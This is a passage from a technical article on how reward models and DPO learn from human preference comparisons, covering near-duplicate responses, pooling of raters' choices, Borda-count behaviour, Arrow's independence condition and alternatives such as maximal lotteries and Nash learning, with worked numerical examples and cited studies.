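Xu and colleagues then trained real reward models on responses to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The two training sets had 800 queries each. In one, each query had one response from each model, while in the other, each had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

GPT-4 also stood in for the human raters. The researchers told it to prefer a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in the other 70%. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both formats. The researchers then tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time. The one trained on sets of four was right less than half the time and tended to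 score GPT-3.5's responses higher.

The ratio rule explains the reversal, because three similar GPT-4 responses share 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. The result also depends on the proportions the researchers chose. With three GPT-4 responses in every set of four, those responses must together get more than 75% of the choices for each to score higher than the GPT-3.5 response. If 80% of the simulated raters had wanted an informative answer, the reward model should have ranked the two kinds correctly, though with too small a gap between their scores.

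The experiment shows that the error can occur in a trained network, but not how often it occurs in practice. It involved no people, and the researchers report results for only one prompt, although they say that others gave similar results. Showing people four responses does not always lead to failure. When Ziegler and colleagues did this with the goal of a positive tone, people preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 88% of the time, but the researchers did not check whether near-duplicates had distorted the scores.

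### A failure that occurs even with pairs

Some methods use the language model's own probabilities as the reward, without comparing them with the original model's. Xu and colleagues examine two such methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, the model should express the first idea 60% of the time.

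Suppose there are 10 equally likely ways to word the first idea and m equally likely ways to word the second. People see one wording of each and choose the first idea 60% of the time. Inclusive learning then makes each wording of the first idea 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. Adding up the wordings, the model expresses the first idea with probability

(1.5 × 10) / (1.5 × 10 + m) = 15 / (15 + m).

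This is 0.6 when m is 10, as intended, but only 0.13 when m is 100. Xu and colleagues prove that SLiC has the same problem. They expect both methods to favor long responses, because a long message can usually be worded in more ways than a short one. They did not test this on real language models.

People's choices in this example fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The error comes from inclusive learning, which applies the odds from pairs to the set of all possible responses, where one idea may have far more near-duplicates than the other.

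With pairs, DPO avoids this problem because its reward compares the tuned model's probability with the original model's. If an idea has many wordings, the original model spreads its probability over them too, so the number of wordings cancels out.

### Splitting rankings into pairs

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the most common approach, which fits a reward model to pairs and then tunes the language model for high reward. They suggest that developers who collect choices from larger sets could convert them into pairs, but warn that the conversion might have other flaws.

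Whether the conversion helps depends on what people report. Suppose people pick only their favorite of a, b and c, and the developer records that the favorite beat each of the other two. In the example above, a beats c in 30% of cases and c beats a in 40%, so c still leads by ln(4/3). When someone picks a, the data do not show that this person also prefers b to c.

A full ranking does show this. If everyone ranks all three responses, a is above c in 60% of the rankings, and the pairs taken from those rankings give a the correct lead of ln(3/2). Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the same rankings also puts a ahead, but by ln 2, as if 67% of people preferred a to c.

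OpenAI used full rankings for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The researchers used rankings to collect comparisons faster, and the paper does not discuss the independence assumption. When they shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

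This method still assumes a kind of independence, namely that someone who ranks a above c in a list of nine would also choose a over c if those were the only options. This assumption is weaker than Luce's condition, because near-duplicates can split first-place votes without changing anyone's ranking. Context effects can still violate the assumption, and may explain some of the reversals that Tripathi and colleagues found in AI judges.

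### Whether the right order is enough

A reward model may not need accurate probabilities. Sun and colleagues argue that it only has to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true scores ranks the same response highest. They call this order consistency. The Bradley–Terry loss is one way to pursue it, but they propose a simpler one. A developer labels every chosen response as a win and every rejected response as a loss, trains an ordinary classifier on the individual responses, and uses its output as the score. They compared the two in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two data sets, and conclude that the classifier is a workable and more flexible alternative.

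This answers the objection that people's choices do not follow a logistic curve. It does not help with choices from larger sets, where the ratio rule can get the order itself wrong. The size of the gaps between scores also matters when tuning includes a drift penalty. Doubling all the scores leaves their order unchanged but has the same effect on the best tuned model as halving β.

The argument also assumes that each response has one true score and that people choose the better response more reliably when the gap is larger. These assumptions imply strong stochastic transitivity, which people often violate. When they do, a Bradley–Terry model can rank the responses incorrectly even if a clear ranking exists.

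### The closest fit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training finds in such cases. They prove that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's predictions. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's actual preferences on the pairs the developer happened to compare.

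The three gambles that Mellers and colleagues studied show how much the weights can matter. The choice probabilities were 0.59 for A over B, 0.72 for B over C and 0.51 for A over C, so the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority in every pair. The table shows the Bradley–Terry fit for different choices of pairs.

| Pairs compared | Fitted order | Predicted probability of A over B |
|---|---|---|
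| All three, equally often | B, A, C | 0.49 |
| Only A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 0.59 |
| Only A–C and B–C | B, A, C | 0.29 |

When all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the model ranks B first because B wins 56.5% of its comparisons on average, compared with 55% for A. If the data leave out comparisons between A and B, the model predicts that people will choose A over B 29% of the time, about half the true figure. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

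Pukdee and colleagues found a similar limit in a synthetic test with 16 items. They trained one reward model on preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another on preferences altered to violate it while keeping the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. With about 131,000 comparisons, both models' scores approached the same target, but the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 0.028 for the first and only to 0.066 for the second.

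They also describe a case in which the preferences in the data follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For each prompt, one process produces the chosen responses and another independently produces the rejected ones. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. Conversely, two such processes can reproduce any preferences that follow the model.

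If developers create a chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are closely linked, and the Bradley–Terry model may fit poorly. Linked pairs can still have preferences that follow the model, so the link is only a warning sign. Pukdee and colleagues note that independence is difficult to test with data as complex as text.

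## What happens when many people's preferences are pooled

Reward models usually learn from many people's choices without data on who made which choice. Even if every rater obeyed Luce's axiom exactly, their pooled choices would generally break the product rule, so no Bradley–Terry model could match them.

### When every rater obeys the axiom

Suppose half of the raters assign values of 9, 1 and 1 to responses a, b and c, and the other half assign values of 9, 9 and 1. The table shows their choice probabilities.

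| Raters | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Everyone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The pooled odds are 7 to 3 for a over b and also for b over c. By the product rule, the odds for a over c should be about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.84, but the actual probability is 0.9. The rule fails because pooling averages probabilities, and an average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

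Pooling can also create cycles. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses abc, bca and cab, and each group gives its favorite a value of 9, its second choice 3 and its last choice 1. No group's preferences form a cycle, but the pooled raters choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each 53% of the time. This is a Condorcet cycle, and a Bradley–Terry model would give all three responses the same score. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that even with three raters, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

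### How a losing option can change the winner

Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each rater always chooses according to their ranking, which is the limiting case of a Bradley–Terry chooser with very large gaps between scores. If the data contain every pair equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry values are about 3.46 for A, 4.69 for B and 1 for C.

| Pair | Share of raters | Fitted probability |
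|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the other options. If the developer removes C, only the comparisons between A and B remain, and the model ranks A first.

The reason lies in how training balances its errors. At the lowest possible loss, no small change to A's score can improve the fit, which requires that

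Σσ(r(A) − r(y)) = ΣP(A ≻ y),

where both sums run over the other options y. The predicted win probabilities for A must therefore add up to the actual ones. The actual total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. A higher score means a higher predicted total, so the scores have to follow the order of these totals. B comes first because its unanimous victory over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

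The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses this way when the data are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to appear, and the model can give each response any score. The result also applies to DPO if the language model is flexible enough, since DPO minimizes the same loss.

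The condition on pairs often fails because developers usually have a language model write both responses, so common responses appear in more comparisons. If the two responses are independent draws, each opponent counts in proportion to how often the model writes it. In the example, A comes first when C makes up less than a fifth of the responses. So the winner depends on what the language model tends to write as well as on what people prefer.

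### Two conditions called independence

The fitted scores obey Luce's IIA because each option has one fixed value. The fitting procedure violates a different condition with the same name, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced for voting rules. Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

To see the violation, suppose the 40% change their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. Nobody has changed their preference between A and B, but A's total rises to 1.6 while B's stays at 1.4, so A now comes first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use this distinction to explain why they find that RLHF violates IIA, while Xu and colleagues, who meant Luce's condition, had found that RLHF satisfies it.

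The violation gives raters a reason to lie. If the 40% really prefer B, then A, then C, they can make B win by claiming to prefer C to A. Just over half of them would need to do this. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this less pressing for language models, which can write an enormous number of responses. They also cite research on simple classifiers, where about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to have a substantial effect.

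Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no deterministic voting rule can satisfy his independence condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one voter a dictator. Bradley–Terry models are therefore not unusual in violating the condition, and it is more useful to ask whether a rule's particular violations are acceptable.

### What happens in trained models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using blue, red and green for A, B and C. They prompted it for its favorite color and simulated a population in which three in five people ranked blue over red over green, and two in five ranked red over green over blue. After training on 2,048 simulated comparisons, the model tuned with standard RLHF output red almost every time. When the researchers left green out of both the prompt and the data, it output blue.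 In a third experiment, the population's preferences formed a cycle, and the model converged on a single color, green, although the preferences gave no reason to favor it over the others.

These simulations had no drift penalty, so small differences in score were decisive. With such a penalty, if the original model wrote A, B and C equally often, a model tuned on the fitted scores would write B 51% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 0.1.

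Siththaranjan and colleagues studied pooling in real data, although the disagreement came from the raters' instructions. In a public data set, raters judged which response was more helpful for half of the comparisons and which was less harmful for the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4% for the harmlessness model.

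The researchers also trained models that give each response a range of possible scores. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of this range reduced the rate from 32% to 13% without changing how accurately the model judged helpfulness. The experiment shows that pooling different criteria affects the scores, but it does not test whether the scores follow the Borda count. The researchers tested that on a small synthetic problem, where the learned scores closely matched the Borda count.

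### When the reward model is less flexible

If everyone prefers one option to another, the Borda count always gives the preferred option the higher score. This property is called Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can fail to satisfy even this property if its scores are weighted sums of a response's features.

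The counterexample has six responses. Three of them, a, b and c, differ considerably, and the other three are near-copies of these. The near-copy of c has slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second. Everyone prefers this copy to c, the minority because it dislikes the first feature, and the majority because it likes both features but cares much more about the second. Training sets the weights mainly to fit the large differences among a, b and c. The fitted model gives the first feature a positive weight and gives the second too little weight to make up for the copy having less of the first, so it scores c above the copy. This mistake adds little to the loss because the two scores are almost equal.

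The fitted model also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever such a ranking exists and the model can express it. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures occur for a wide class of loss functions, so replacing the logistic curve does not help. Their results are theoretical, and large neural networks are much more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features. Still, any network that has to score new responses is restricted in some way, and the proof shows that the Borda count's guarantees do not necessarily hold under such restrictions.

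### What pairs cannot reveal

A developer might try to avoid these problems by finding the groups of raters and modeling each one separately. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible in general if each person makes only one choice between two responses. In their proof, half of the population has exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Choices on every pair then split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent, so more data of this kind would not help.

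Offering people three responses at once can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of the people give a, b and c values of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half give them values of 1, 3 and 9. Every pair splits 50–50, but when offered all three, people choose a 38% of the time, b 23% and c 38%. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time, as Luce's IIA requires when every pair splits evenly, so the divided population violates IIA.

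Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices among three responses can identify the whole distribution of preferences. Their result assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, and that the number of people is unlimited. The developer must then fit a model with several groups. Fitting a single ratio rule to the same choices would bring back the problem Xu and colleagues found, in which near-duplicate responses split the majority's choices.

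There are other remedies besides larger option sets. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that two choices from the same person are enough to estimate how much people's score differences vary, which standard methods cannot do with anonymous data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that repeating questions to the same rater can separate lasting disagreement from noise, and that letting raters abstain shows how often a forced choice hides a lack of preference.

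### Alternatives and their costs

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns a probability for each option. Let m(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σp(x)q(y)m(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all x and y. If one draws an option from each lottery and asks a random person to choose, the option from p wins at least half the time. An option that beats every other by a majority, known as a Condorcet winner, gets a probability of 1. In the example this is A. When three options form a symmetrical cycle, each gets one third. Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of Arrow's condition, which is possible because they are not deterministic.

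Nash learning from human feedback leads to the same result by treating training as a game between two language models. Raheja and Pochhi define its goal as a model whose responses people prefer to those of any other model at least half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random and there is no drift penalty. In their color experiments, a method of this kind chose blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option, and chose each color about a third of the time when preferences formed a cycle. The comparison with RLHF gave this method a slight advantage because it used the vote shares in the data directly, while RLHF had to learn a reward model.

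In this method, the language model writes several responses, and each one's reward is its average probability of beating the others. This is a Borda count in which the opponents are the responses the model currently writes. In the example, B has the highest reward at first because it always beats C. As training makes C rarer, that advantage shrinks, and A's reward passes B's once C's share falls below one fifth.

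Nash learning usually relies on a general preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will choose. Such a model does not have to satisfy the product rule or even transitivity, but it has many more quantities to estimate. For ten responses, a Bradley–Terry model has nine score differences to estimate, while a general preference model has 45 separate probabilities. Developers also lose the single score that lets them rank a large batch of responses without comparing them in pairs. A maximal lottery can also produce poor results for minorities. In the example, it always returns A, which 40% of people like least.

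A narrower fix addresses near-duplicates, which can change the result even when people see only pairs. Suppose the data include three additional copies of A, and people choose between copies at random. Each of the four copies then totals 2.7 wins against the five other responses, while B totals 2.6, so the copies move ahead of B although nobody's preferences have changed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard fitting has this weakness and proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. Counting the four copies as one response restores the original scores. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates changed the weighted scores much less than the standard ones.

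Weighting requires a measure of how similar two responses are, and it doesn't resolve the original disagreement, because B still comes first. The same paper proves that for any RLHF method there is a population for which the method's output is arbitrarily far from the average of people's scores.

### The case for the standard method

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing many tests from voting theory, because a developer typically pays only one person to judge each pair of responses. If exactly one rater compares each pair of responses to a prompt, every vote share is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda total is the number of opponents it beats. A response that beats all the others has the highest possible total and ranks first. If the recorded choices agree with a ranking, the reward model returns that ranking.

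But the "majority" in this theorem is a single rater's choice on each pair. If a different random rater judges each pair in the example, A beats both opponents 36% of the time, B does so 40% of the time, and otherwise the three choices form a cycle. The reward model follows the recorded choices, yet it ranks B first slightly more often than A. A network that learns from many similar prompts also combines different raters' choices, so the split in the population's votes matters again. Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with majorities as "largely incidental" and attribute it to limited budgets.

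For data with several raters per pair, they propose replacing the individual votes with a single label for the majority's choice. If every pair appears once and the scores are unrestricted, the reward model then ranks options by how many others they beat, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two options, B one and C none. This satisfies the majority conditions and Pareto optimality, but it treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums of features, any rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair fails Pareto optimality. They construct a rule that avoids this failure by adding unanimous preferences as constraints, but it requires data on the majority's choice and any unanimous preference for every pair.

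It is also not obvious that A should win. A is the last choice of 40% of people, while B is everyone's first or second choice. If each step in a person's ranking matters equally, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, B averages 1.4 points and A 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own preferences, so ranking by Borda count favors options that most people find fairly good. When a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, that may be a better aim than satisfying a narrow majority. Dai and Fleisig point out that a reward model has to score responses nobody has seen yet, rather than elect a single winner, so some requirements for elections have no clear counterpart.

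The Borda count's weakness is that percentiles don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose users are mostly high-income and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. Including it raises the average value to users by 1.2, but both the Borda count and majority rule would leave it out.

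Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky because a small group with extreme views could then determine the chatbot's behavior. When hidden differences between people affect every option in the same random way, the Borda ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons alone. For example, the Pell Grant data would look the same if the benefit to low-income students were worth 1 instead of 10, and leaving the information out would then be better on average.
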